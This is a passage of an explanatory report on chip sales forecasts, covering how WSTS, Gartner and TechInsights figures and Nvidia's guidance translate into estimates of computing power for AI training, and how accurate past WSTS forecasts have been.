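# Chip Sales Forecasts and the Future Supply of Computing Power for Training AI

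## What chip sales figures measure and what a training run needs

Chip sales forecasts are estimates of how much money buyers worldwide will spend on semiconductors in the next year or two. Chipmakers and investors use them for planning. People who forecast AI use them to estimate how much computing power AI companies will have for training, the process in which computers adjust the numbers inside an AI model until it does its tasks well. Companies have generally needed more computing power to train more capable models, so chip sales forecasts are indirect evidence of how fast AI will improve.

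In December 2025, the standard industry forecast put chip sales at nearly $1 trillion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales up 4.7% in October* (2025). A year later, the same forecasters expected $1.8 trillion. Memory chips, whose prices had risen sharply, made up about 79 percent of the expected growth from 2025, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026). Estimating how much extra computing power AI companies would get from this growth first requires knowing what the sales figures count.

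### What counts as a chip sale

The figures come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies that dates from 1986. It collects sales data from its members and is the industry's only source of monthly shipment statistics, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Market researchers from the member companies meet every May and November to draw up a forecast.

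The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of the American chip industry, publishes the WSTS sales figures every month and endorses the WSTS forecast. Its members account for 99 percent of the US industry by revenue and include nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 9.2% Month-to-Month in May* (2026).

SIA's monthly sales figures are three-month averages, so a sudden jump in sales shows up in them a third at a time over three months. The September 2026 figure was $172.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). That is a third of the July-to-September total of $517.7 billion, which Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026) reported on 4 November, about a month after the quarter ended.

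A sale enters the statistics when a chip company bills a customer for a finished product. In the rules for its 2018 reports, WSTS (2017) includes packaged chips that the maker has tested and marked, as well as bare chips and whole wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) that the maker has tested. The figures exclude the price of the phone or server that later contains the chip.

WSTS assigns each sale to the region where the maker ships the product, which may not be where it is used. Asia Pacific outside Japan accounted for 55 percent of chip sales by value in 2025. Most chips have nothing to do with AI, and the regional split is a poor guide to where AI chips are used. *AI chips*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States.

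WSTS sorts sales into seven main categories. Logic chips, which compute, and memory chips, which store data, together brought in two-thirds of the industry's revenue in 2025.

| Category | What it includes | Sales in 2025 ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Most digital chips that compute, including AI chips and phone processors | 299.5 | 37.6% |
| Memory | DRAM, which loses its data without power, and flash, which keeps it | 230.0 | 28.9% |
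| Analog | Chips for continuously varying signals, such as those that regulate power | 86.5 | 10.9% |
| Micro | The central processors of PCs and servers, and the small controllers in cars and appliances | 84.9 | 10.7% |
| Optoelectronics | Image sensors, LEDs, lasers for optical cables | 43.0 | 5.4% |
| Discretes | Single components such as transistors and diodes | 30.7 | 3.9% |
| Sensors and actuators | Devices that measure pressure, motion or magnetic fields, or that turn signals into movement | 20.9 | 2.6% |
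| Total | | 795.6 | 100% |

Neither the 2018 rules nor the 2026 forecasts have a separate category for AI chips. The rules also give companies some leeway in reporting a package that combines several kinds of chip. A company should split the amount billed between categories where it can, and otherwise report all of it under the category that best fits the product's function. An AI chip usually shares its package with a lot of memory, so the price may be split between memory and logic or counted entirely as logic. The published totals don't show which.

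All these figures are in dollars, and the WSTS forecast of December 2026 did not include a projection of the number of chips. The difference between dollar sales and the number of chips matters most when prices change. In the third quarter of 2026, chip sales were 146.8 percent higher than a year earlier, but the area of silicon wafers that suppliers shipped rose by only 13.4 percent, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Increase 13.4% Year-on-Year in Q3 2026* (2026). Wafer area is a rough gauge of chip output, because wafers take months to become chips and newer factories fit more circuitry onto each square inch, but the industry clearly did not make two and a half times as many chips.

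### AI chips and units of computing power

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the enormous number of simple calculations that AI models require, many of them at the same time. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data centre GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the video hardware they were developed from) and Google's TPUs.

A product sold as one AI chip contains processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the world's leading AI processors and joins them to the HBM using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. HBM is the most expensive component, and its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it.

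The basic unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, is the number of these operations per second and measures a chip's speed. The total amount of computing a training run needs is measured in FLOP.

A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Two correct estimates of the same cluster's speed can therefore differ by a factor of two if one assumes 16-bit numbers and the other 8-bit.

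AI chips vary so much in speed that a simple count of them means little. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia had about half of the units but over 66 percent of the computing power, which implies that its average chip was about twice as fast as the average chip from the others. To add up different models, forecasters use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, does the conversion with peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic:

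H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Growth in H100e can therefore differ from growth in the number of chips. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were faster.

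Epoch AI acknowledges a weakness in this unit. It reflects a chip's peak speed on paper, but actual performance also depends on how fast chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year according to an index that accounts for memory and communication, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit speed alone grew 2.6-fold.

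Price-performance is the computing power a buyer gets per dollar spent on chips. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, about six times as much. The H100 also performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 is about a hundred times as fast as a P100.

### How much computing one training run uses

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. It follows from four quantities:

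training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips, and because hardware breaks down during a run that lasts for months.

Take a developer that trains a model on 500,000 H100s for 100 days, with 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 40 percent. At peak speed the chips together would perform 500,000 × 1e15 = 5e20 FLOP/s. At 40 percent of that they achieve 2e20. A hundred days have 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses

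2e20 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 s ≈ 1.7e27 FLOP.

Because the formula multiplies its quantities, a developer can make up for less of one with more of another. Half as many chips would reach the same total if they ran for 200 days instead of 100, or if each were twice as fast. The same chips working with 8-bit numbers would reach about 3.5e27 FLOP if utilisation held up.

At the H100's release price, these 500,000 chips would cost $17 billion, not counting the servers, the network and the building. That is about 2 percent of the world's chip sales in 2025. Even a very large training run thus accounts for a small share of the total that WSTS reports, and that total could rise or fall by tens of billions of dollars for reasons unrelated to AI.

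Chip sales figures measure a flow, the computing power sold in a month, quarter or year, while a training run draws on a stock, all the computing power installed at a given moment. Sales add to that stock, and it shrinks as owners retire chips.

The stock of chips can keep growing while sales fall. Suppose companies have 16 million H100e installed, 6 million of which arrived in the past year, and they buy only 3 million the next year. Sales have halved, but the stock has grown to 19 million, or slightly less after some old chips are retired. A forecast of falling chip sales therefore implies slower growth in computing power, and the total would shrink only if purchases collapsed.

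When sales grow quickly, the stock consists mostly of recent purchases. If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times that of the year before, roughly the pace Epoch AI has found since 2024, the last two years account for 84 percent (1 − 1/2.5²) of all the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI therefore does not deduct retired chips from its totals. It also counts chips once they reach the buyer, whether or not they are running yet, so its totals are somewhat higher than the stock in use.

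### From sales figures to a training run

Companies that train AI rarely disclose how much computing power they use for it. The largest report their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets, but that total combines chips with land, buildings and power supplies. Chip sellers publish more, but the level of detail varies. Nvidia has given the most informative figures on its shipments, while Epoch AI has to rely largely on indirect evidence for Amazon's Trainium chips.

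Industry sales figures appear every month on a fixed schedule, and WSTS offers four decades of them for free. They also come with a forecast, whereas a company's results describe the quarter that has just ended. Estimating how large a training run could be in two years requires a forecast because it depends on chips that haven't been made yet.

A forecaster has to estimate eight quantities to get from a chip sales figure to a statement about AI, and each estimate can be wrong in a different way.

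1. **Total chip sales.** The forecast can miss badly, and a change in prices can look like a change in supply.
2. **AI share of sales.** WSTS has no category for AI chips, so this share comes from other estimates with other definitions.
3. **Number of chips.** Dividing revenue by price requires an average price, which sellers seldom publish and which shifts with every new model.
4. **Computing power sold.** Chips differ greatly in speed, and peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work.
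5. **Installed stock.** Chips can wait months for a building or for electricity, and nobody knows exactly when owners retire old ones.
6. **Share used by one developer.** Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, often on terms that outsiders cannot see.
7. **Largest training run.** A developer also needs its chips for experiments and for serving customers, and utilisation may disappoint.
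8. **AI progress.** Better algorithms and data improve models too, so the same training compute can give quite different results.

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, expected AI data centres to account for 36.5 percent of semiconductor revenue in 2026, or about $568 billion of its $1,555 billion forecast for the whole market. This category includes ordinary processors, network chips, power management chips and a great deal of memory, as well as AI chips. Dividing the whole $568 billion by the price of an AI chip would therefore give far too many chips.

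Errors also compound, because most of the steps are multiplications. Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales, one of the better-documented parts of the chain, typically have a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction. If six independent steps each had that margin, the combined margin would be about 2.7 times in either direction (1.5 raised to the power √6). If all six were off by the full 1.5 times in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of about 11.

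The errors are also not fully independent. A rise in memory prices increases total chip sales, and it can increase the share of those sales that goes to AI data centres, because they buy so much memory. A forecaster who multiplies total sales by that share would then count the price rise twice, even though it added no AI chips.

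## Who forecasts chip sales, and how

Chipmakers, market research firms and AI chip designers all publish forecasts of chip sales. They count different things, and some profit when other people expect high sales. WSTS is the best place to start, because several of the other forecasters use its data.

### The WSTS procedure

Companies that join WSTS must report their revenue regularly and pay a membership fee. In return, they receive figures for the whole market, covering more than 150 products in four regions, according to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*.

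The members also produce the forecast. Each company sends WSTS its market expectations for the next four years, and WSTS combines them statistically. Marketing experts from the member companies then meet to review and adjust the result and agree on a consensus. WSTS scheduled its autumn 2026 meeting for 16 to 19 November in Kobe, Japan, and published the forecast on 1 December. Members receive the full forecast, and WSTS publishes a condensed version covering only the main product groups.

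The experts know things that outsiders don't. *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) mentions customers' orders, the status of contracts and the development of new products. (Steinmeister is affiliated with the German chipmaker Infineon, a WSTS member.) The official statistics available to the experts end with the previous quarter. Their published consensus gives single figures without ranges, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

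Between meetings, WSTS updates the forecast by formula, replacing the latest quarter's forecast with actual sales and keeping the growth rates it had assumed for later quarters. These updates usually come in February and August, though the next one is due on 2 March 2027, according to Libnanews. WSTS warned in both *Global Semiconductor Market show continued growth in Q2* (2025) and *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) that the updated figures "are not new forecast values".

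The formula can still change the total a lot. WSTS forecast 2026 sales of about $1,511 billion in June and $1,655 billion in August, an increase of $144 billion. First-quarter sales were about $299 billion, or three times the March average in SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 11% Month-to-Month in April* (2026). Subtracting these leaves $1,212 billion for the rest of the year in the June forecast and $1,356 billion in the August update, which is 12 percent more.

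If growth rates are left unchanged, a second quarter that beats the forecast by 12 percent also raises every later quarter by 12 percent. Second-quarter sales were about $403 billion, roughly $43 billion more than the June forecast implied. The remaining $100 billion or so came from the formula, which carried the higher sales forward into the second half of the year. The figures for 2027 fit this explanation. The June forecast for that year was $1,914 billion, according to *今年全球半導體市場規模 估激增90% 突破1.5兆美元* (鍾, 2026). Adding 12 percent gives about $2.1 trillion, the figure WSTS published in August.

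SIA endorsed the June 2026 WSTS forecast six days after its release and makes no forecast of its own. News stories about an "SIA forecast" and a "WSTS forecast" therefore describe the same numbers, and their agreement is not extra evidence. SIA also represents the industry in Washington, and in the same announcement its president, John Neuffer, urged political leaders to advance policies that would help America capture more of the expected growth. A high forecast helps that argument, although SIA did not produce the numbers.

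### How AI chips enter the statistics

The largest gap in the WSTS data concerns AI chips. Aasholm, who compiles his own figures on the chip supply chain, writes in *The Semiconductor Industry Overview, Q4-25* (2026) that none of the AI compute companies are WSTS members. In March 2026, WSTS's *Member Companies* listed nearly 50 names, and Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Google and Amazon were not among them. The list does include Taiwan Semiconductor Co., which is a different company from TSMC. The main HBM manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, are members, so WSTS gets their sales figures directly.

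The AI chip designers could join WSTS. Its *Membership* states that companies without their own factories are eligible, and the 2025 fee for the largest companies was $26,000, a trivial amount for Nvidia. A more likely obstacle is that members have to share their sales data, and a company that dominates its market has little to learn from the exchange.

WSTS adds estimates for companies that don't report to it. Aasholm considers it obvious that the totals include Nvidia. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, so its past sales are not especially hard to estimate. But its quarters don't match the calendar (one ended on 26 April 2026), so anyone who wants monthly figures has to decide how to divide the revenue between months.

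The forecast is harder to correct for missing members. Nobody from Nvidia or Broadcom takes part in the meetings as a member, so the consensus on AI processors comes from people at other companies. Some of them have useful information. SK Hynix, for example, knows how much HBM its customers have ordered, which limits how many AI chips those customers can build, but it doesn't necessarily know what the finished chips will cost.

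Apple and Google put large numbers of their own chips into their products and data centres. These chips have no selling prices comparable to those of chips on the open market, and Aasholm leaves them out of his totals. The WSTS rules for 2018 do cover chips that a semiconductor company makes for one customer, and the maker reports what it bills. Under such a rule, TPUs that Broadcom supplies to Google would count at the price Google pays Broadcom.

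That price can be much lower than the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75 percent in the quarter that ended in July 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). At that margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to produce sells for $40,000. If a cloud company replaced it with an equally fast chip of its own that cost $20,000, recorded chip sales would fall by half but computing power would stay the same.

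Memory creates the opposite risk, because WSTS could count it twice. Suppose SK Hynix sells Nvidia $10 billion of HBM, and Nvidia builds it into servers that it sells for $60 billion. The two companies' revenues add up to $70 billion, but the final buyers have paid only $60 billion. To correct for this, WSTS would have to subtract $10 billion from one company's revenue. Aasholm describes this as a risk but doesn't show that WSTS makes the mistake. If it does, the error grows when memory prices rise.

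It is also unclear how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from chips in the ordinary sense. Most of that revenue comes from complete systems, some of which weigh two tons and have liquid cooling. Aasholm counts all of it as semiconductor sales, which brings him closer to the WSTS totals. WSTS may therefore count most of it too, in which case the chip statistics include some spending on metal frames, pumps and cables.

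### Other forecasters and what they count

Gartner is especially useful for questions about AI because it estimates AI's share of the chip market. In August 2026, it expected AI data centres to account for 36.5 percent of semiconductor revenue in 2026 and more than 53 percent by 2030. The announcement didn't include total semiconductor revenue for 2030, so readers can't convert that year's share into dollars.

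In April, Gartner had expected AI semiconductors to account for around 30 percent of a $1.3 trillion market in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Gartner* (2026). That is about $390 billion, compared with the $568 billion that follows from the August figures. But the April share was for "AI semiconductors", while the August share was for the "AI data center ecosystem", which may be a broader category. Gartner had also raised its forecast for memory revenue from three times the 2025 level to almost four times, and AI data centres use a lot of memory. The 46 percent increase therefore doesn't show that Gartner expected 46 percent more AI chips.

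Unlike the public WSTS forecast, the research firm TechInsights' forecast covers the number of chips and their average prices as well as dollar sales, according to its *Semiconductor Forecast Q4 2025 Update* (2025). TechInsights forecasts these figures five years ahead for each type of device and updates them every quarter. Separate figures for units and prices make it much easier to tell a price rise from an increase in supply, but a count of all logic chips is of little use for estimating computing power for AI.

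TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) forecasts that the market will grow by 26 percent to $1,046.8 billion. This implies sales of about $831 billion in 2025, $35 billion more than the WSTS total. Gartner's figure for 2025 lies between the two. The forecasters' figures for 2025 differ by about 4 percent even though the year is over, probably because they define the market differently and make different estimates for companies that don't report.

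| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Sales in 2025 ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSTS, as reported by Libnanews | December 2026 | 795.6 | 1,803 | All chips by category, with no category for AI |
| Gartner | August 2026 | 809.0 | 1,555 | All chips, with a share for AI data centres |
| TechInsights | February 2026 | about 831 | 1,047 | All chips, with separate forecasts of units and prices |

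The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly because they were made at different times. Gartner's forecast of $1,555 billion is more fairly compared with the WSTS update from the same month, which was $100 billion higher. Part of that gap may come from the WSTS formula, since Gartner's analysts could decide that the strong second quarter would not fully carry over.

Several smaller forecasters start from WSTS data and add their own judgement. *AI Drives Strong Semiconductor Market in 2025-2026* (Jewell, 2026) started from the WSTS total for 2025. In August, the British firm Future Horizons (2026) used the same statistics as WSTS but was much more pessimistic. It pointed out that higher prices had driven most of the growth, argued that prices would inevitably fall again, and thought that the whole market might shrink. These forecasters' disagreements with WSTS about the future are more informative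 than their agreement about current sales, which mostly repeats WSTS data.

Some forecasts cover only part of the market. The chip distributor Avnet Silica expects sales to grow 10.7 percent in 2027, from $453 billion to $502 billion, according to ETN's *Sirumarkkina kasvaa, mutta toimitusajat pitenevät* (2026). WSTS expects 44 percent growth, but both could be right because Avnet Silica's figures leave out about three quarters of the sales that WSTS counts.

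All these firms earn money from their reputation for knowing the market, but their incentives differ. A large research firm has reason to stay fairly close to other forecasters, since an unusual forecast that turns out wrong is embarrassing, while a small firm can attract attention by disagreeing. WSTS members use the forecast for their own planning, so a bad one would hurt them, though they may not want to reveal their expectations to competitors. None of these forecasters gains as directly from a high forecast as a company that sells AI chips does.

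### What AI chip makers tell investors

AI chip makers know their own customers better than anyone at a WSTS meeting does. Their statements about future sales vary widely in how much they commit the company or its customers.

Guidance is a company's formal forecast of its own results, usually for the next quarter. Investors punish companies that miss it, so managers tend to choose a number they are confident of reaching. A purchase order is a customer's promise to buy certain products, although the contract may let the customer delay or cancel. Visibility is a vaguer term for sales that managers think they can foresee, and may include both firm orders and purchases customers have only discussed. The addressable market is the total customers might spend on a type of product, including on competitors' products.

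Nvidia's statements show why these terms matter. In March 2026, the company announced that it saw at least $1 trillion of demand for its two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. That figure covered 2025 through 2027, while its previous figure of $500 billion covered only 2025 and 2026, as BTW Media points out. The average per year therefore rose by one third, from $250 billion to $333 billion. Both figures included 2025, which was already over when Nvidia announced the new one.

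News reports described Nvidia's $1 trillion figure inconsistently. Invezz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang sees $1T AI chip demand by 2027* referred to purchase orders, Reuters called it a revenue opportunity, and BTW Media reported that Nvidia called it "visibility" in its own presentation. Nvidia has not published a breakdown by contract, so outsiders don't know how much of the $1 trillion was already on order. The figure also left out standalone central processors, networking chips and some newer AI products, so it was narrower than Nvidia's total revenue and much narrower than the world market for AI chips.

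In August 2026, Nvidia forecast a full year ahead for the first time, saying it expected revenue to grow by 70 percent in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028). Gerut calculates that this would bring revenue to between $690 billion and $700 billion. Analysts had expected about $570 billion. The forecast was preliminary, and the year it used as a baseline, fiscal 2027, still had five months to go. Nvidia also gave its usual quarterly guidance, forecasting revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter.

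The August forecast is hard to compare with the $1 trillion from March because it covers all of Nvidia's products and a different period. It implies revenue of about $410 billion in fiscal 2027 and about $1.1 trillion for the two fiscal years together. That is more than Nvidia announced in March for three calendar years, but some of the difference comes from products the March figure left out.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's August forecast of 70 percent growth reflected what its suppliers would allow it to deliver, and that demand was growing much faster. The forecast is therefore partly a forecast of production, which determines the supply of computing power more directly than demand does.

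The forecast is still in dollars, so it includes any price increases. Bill Birmingham, an investment manager at Rex Financial, wrote that Nvidia had been raising its prices by about 15 percent because of the cost of memory. If that increase applied to all sales in fiscal 2028 and to none in fiscal 2027, sales volume would grow by only 48 percent (1.70 ÷ 1.15 = 1.48).

AMD and Broadcom have published projections of the markets they hope to sell to. AMD told investors in November 2025 that it expected its addressable market in data centres to reach $1 trillion by 2030, with other companies supplying most of it. Broadcom estimated in December 2024 that three large customers would create a market of $60 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2027 for the kinds of AI processors and networking chips it makes. Adding these projections to Nvidia's would count much of the same spending more than once.

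Investors reward companies for raising their forecasts. In June 2026, Broadcom repeated its target for AI chips without raising it, and its shares fell 13 percent in after-hours trading, according to a headline accompanying 鍾's article. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4 percent after its August forecast. A high forecast can also persuade suppliers to build factories and customers to order early. But companies that promise too much disappoint investors later, so quarterly guidance deserves more trust than a market projection for 2030.

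Nvidia's spending commitments are better evidence of its expectations than its announcements are, because the company would lose a lot of money if demand failed to appear. Gerut reports that its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion. However, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, attributed the increase to rising memory costs, so it does not show that Nvidia reserved more than twice as many components.

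### What could cancel orders

Chip buyers sometimes order more than they need during a shortage because they expect suppliers to deliver only part of each order. Once supply improves, they cancel the excess. This can turn small changes in final customers' demand into large changes in orders further up the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Steinmeister and Pauly list it among the reasons the chip market is hard to forecast.

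The conditions for duplicate ordering existed in autumn 2026. ETN reported that delivery times for many types of memory and processors had reached at least 26 weeks, and Huang described Nvidia's entire supply chain as running flat out. No public evidence shows how many AI chip orders are duplicates, but the possibility is a reason to give more weight to suppliers' capacity to deliver than to customers' orders.

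Financing is a more specific risk for AI chips. The largest cloud companies can pay for many of their chips from profits. AI developers and smaller cloud companies depend more on investors and lenders, and now also get support from Nvidia itself. Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It has also given guarantees that could cost it up to $108.5 billion, mostly for a site in Ohio where OpenAI will lease computers with Nvidia chips.

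Critics call this circular financing because some of the money that supports the customers comes back to Nvidia as revenue. If customers can afford the chips only with Nvidia's help, Nvidia's sales overstate what they would buy on their own. Kress replied that independent lenders assess every deal and that the supply of computing power limits the developers' growth. Investors seem to have taken the risk seriously. In July, after reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI, the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years rose from 0.40 to 0.82 percent of the insured amount, according to Birmingham.

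Doubts about AI spending grew in the autumn. On 3 November, SIA reported that September sales had more than doubled in a year. Two days later, the PHLX index of chip company shares fell 12.25 percent. EconoTimes cautioned that the timing did not show that the two were connected. Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares and can make lenders more cautious, although they don't cancel any orders by themselves.

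WSTS's November meeting was due to begin 11 days after the fall in share prices, but its new forecast for 2027 was still 36 percent higher than June's. The experts may have known that their order books were full, or they may have been slow to react to a change in their customers' finances. *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei named two risks to the new forecast. Stricter regulation of data centres after the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections could slow construction, and buyers of Nvidia's chips could have trouble paying for them.

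Some cancellations would have little effect on sales as long as other customers are waiting to buy. Kress expected the AI developers to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, but argued that if one of them changed its plans, Nvidia could sell the chips to somebody else.

A rough calculation shows how much unmet demand could offset cancellations by AI developers. If Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2027 is 100, its forecast for the next year is 170. If demand doubled to 200, customers would want 30 more than Nvidia could supply. AI developers account for a quarter of the forecast, or 42.5. If they cancelled all of it and the other customers bought the extra 30, Nvidia would still sell 157.5, and revenue would grow by 58 percent instead of 70.

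The calculation assumes the other customers keep their plans. A general loss of confidence in AI would affect many of them at once, including the cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers. Nvidia would then have fewer buyers for the cancelled chips and might also have to pay out on its guarantees.

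## How accurate chip sales forecasts have been

Every autumn, WSTS publishes a forecast for the following year. For the years 2000 to 2019, these forecasts missed actual growth by an average of 9.6 percentage points, in a market that grew by an average of 6.4 percent a year. Most of the error came from a few years in which sales rose or fell sharply. The forecast for 2026 is on course to miss by more than any of these forecasts did.

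### One quarter ahead

Steinmeister and Pauly ran what they believe is the first systematic test of WSTS forecasts. They used sales data for 110 product categories, ranging from individual chip types to the whole market. They compared WSTS's next-quarter forecasts for January 2018 to August 2023 with those of eight statistical and machine-learning models and a combination of all eight. Eleven of the WSTS forecasts came from expert meetings, and twelve were updates calculated by formula. The models used only past sales in the category they were forecasting.

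The main measure was the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual sales. Because the differences are squared, one miss of $10 million counts as much as a hundred misses of $1 million.

| Sales data given to the models | Best model compared with WSTS experts | Best model compared with WSTS formula |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of the previous quarter | 33% higher error | 66% lower error |
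| Also the first month of the quarter being forecast | 36% lower error | 90% lower error |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than every model's when the models had data only up to the previous quarter. But the experts meet in the middle of the quarter they are forecasting, when they probably know their own companies' sales for the first month of that quarter. WSTS also publishes the whole market's sales for that month at the same time as the forecast. When the models were also given this figure, the best of them beat the experts.

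Part of this improvement is automatic, because a model that knows one month out of three has only two left to predict. Steinmeister and Pauly estimate that this alone would reduce the mean squared error by about a third. That would take the best model's error from 33 percent above the experts' to about 11 percent below it. The rest of the gain came from better forecasts of the remaining two months.

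The second comparison shows how quickly a forecast goes out of date, but it doesn't prove that models are better forecasters, because the experts could not see the whole market's first-month sales when they met. Readers can improve on a WSTS forecast's figure for the current quarter on the day it appears by using the monthly sales published with it.

The formula had a much larger squared error than the best models given equal data, mainly because of a few categories, including the total market, where a small percentage error is a lot of money. Its average percentage error was about the same as theirs.

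The study covers forecasts one quarter ahead, but forecasting AI requires looking one to five years ahead. The experts' main advantage is their knowledge of orders and contracts, which probably helps less over longer periods. The test also ended in August 2023, before most of the growth in AI chip sales.

### One year ahead

WSTS's old announcements make it possible to check forecasts over a longer period. The table below compares the growth WSTS forecast each autumn for the following year with actual growth.

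The forecasts for 2000 and 2001 come from the Dutch magazine Computable, and the one for 2002 comes from Semiconductor Digest (2001). The other forecasts come from WSTS's announcements or SIA's summaries of them. Most of the actual growth rates come from later WSTS announcements. Exceptions include the rates for 2000 (CIOL's *Chip sales continue four-month slide*), 2002 (Vision Systems Design), 2005 (Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry to show gradual improvement in 2006*) and 2013 (Semiconductor Intelligence's *2014 Semiconductor Growth could be Double 2013 Rate*, 2014). The actual rates for 2004, 2008, 2011, 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2019 were calculated from sales totals.

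| Year | Growth forecast the previous autumn (%) | Actual growth (%) | Actual minus forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +18.7 | +37 | +18.3 |
| 2001 | +20.3 | −32 | −52.3 |
| 2002 | +2.6 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2003 | +16.6 | +18.3 | +1.7 |
| 2004 | +19.4 | +28.0 | +8.6 |
| 2005 | +1.2 | +6.8 | +5.6 |
| 2006 | +8.0 | +8.9 | +0.9 |
| 2007 | +8.6 | +3.2 | −5.4 |
| 2008 | +9.1 | −2.7 | −11.8 |
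| 2009 | −2.2 | −9.0 | −6.8 |
| 2010 | +12.2 | +31.8 | +19.6 |
| 2011 | +4.5 | +0.4 | −4.1 |
| 2012 | +2.6 | −2.7 | −5.3 |
| 2013 | +4.5 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| 2014 | +4.1 | +9.9 | +5.8 |
| 2015 | +3.4 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| 2016 | +1.4 | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2017 | +3.3 | +21.7 | +18.4 |
| 2018 | +6.8 | +13.7 | +6.9 |
| 2019 | +2.6 | −12.1 | −14.7 |

The mean absolute error, which ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low, is 9.6 percentage points. The year 2001 accounts for more than a quarter of the total error, and without it the mean falls to 7.3 points. In half of the years the error was below 6 points.

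A forecast of 6.4 percent growth every year, the average for the whole period, would have missed by an average of 11.8 percentage points. WSTS did somewhat better, even though nobody could have known that average in advance. Assuming that each year's growth would match the previous year's would have produced an average error of 17.0 points from 2001 to 2019, compared with 9.1 for WSTS. The WSTS forecasts therefore improve on these simple rules, but they still miss much of the variation from year to year.

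WSTS was too optimistic in ten of these twenty years and too pessimistic in the other ten, so its forecasts don't need a general correction up or down. Their main weakness is that they vary much less than the market does. Sales fell in six of the years, but WSTS forecast a decline for only one of them, 2009, when the financial crisis had already begun. Sales grew by more than 20 percent in each of four other years. WSTS forecast growth that high only once, for 2001, and sales fell by almost a third that year.

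The forecasts WSTS published in 2005 and 2012 were within one percentage point of the next year's growth, as was the 2015 forecast in SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase in October*. All three came before years when sales changed fairly little. The average error was 4.3 points in the twelve years when sales rose or fell by less than 10 percent, and 17.6 points in the other eight. A forecast of moderate growth is thus quite accurate in ordinary years, but readers can't know beforehand whether a year will be ordinary.

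Forecasts in the early 2020s had similar problems. WSTS (2019) expected growth of 5.9 percent in 2020, and near the end of that year WSTS (2020) estimated it at 5.1 percent. The forecast was close partly by luck, because forecasters had expected the world economy to improve and had not foreseen the pandemic. WSTS then forecast growth of 8.4 percent for 2021, but sales grew by about 26 percent. As in 2009, experts recognised the next downturn but underestimated it. In November 2022, with the downturn already under way, WSTS forecast a decline of 4.1 percent for 2023, but sales fell by about 8 percent.

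### How forecasts change during the year

When a WSTS forecast is far off, WSTS usually takes several revisions to correct it. In autumn 2000, WSTS expected sales to grow by 20.3 percent in 2001, 11.1 percent in 2002 and 10.4 percent in 2003, according to Computable. SIA, which then still made its own forecasts, expected 22 percent in 2001. By February 2001, SIA was warning that growth might be only 10 percent, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported.

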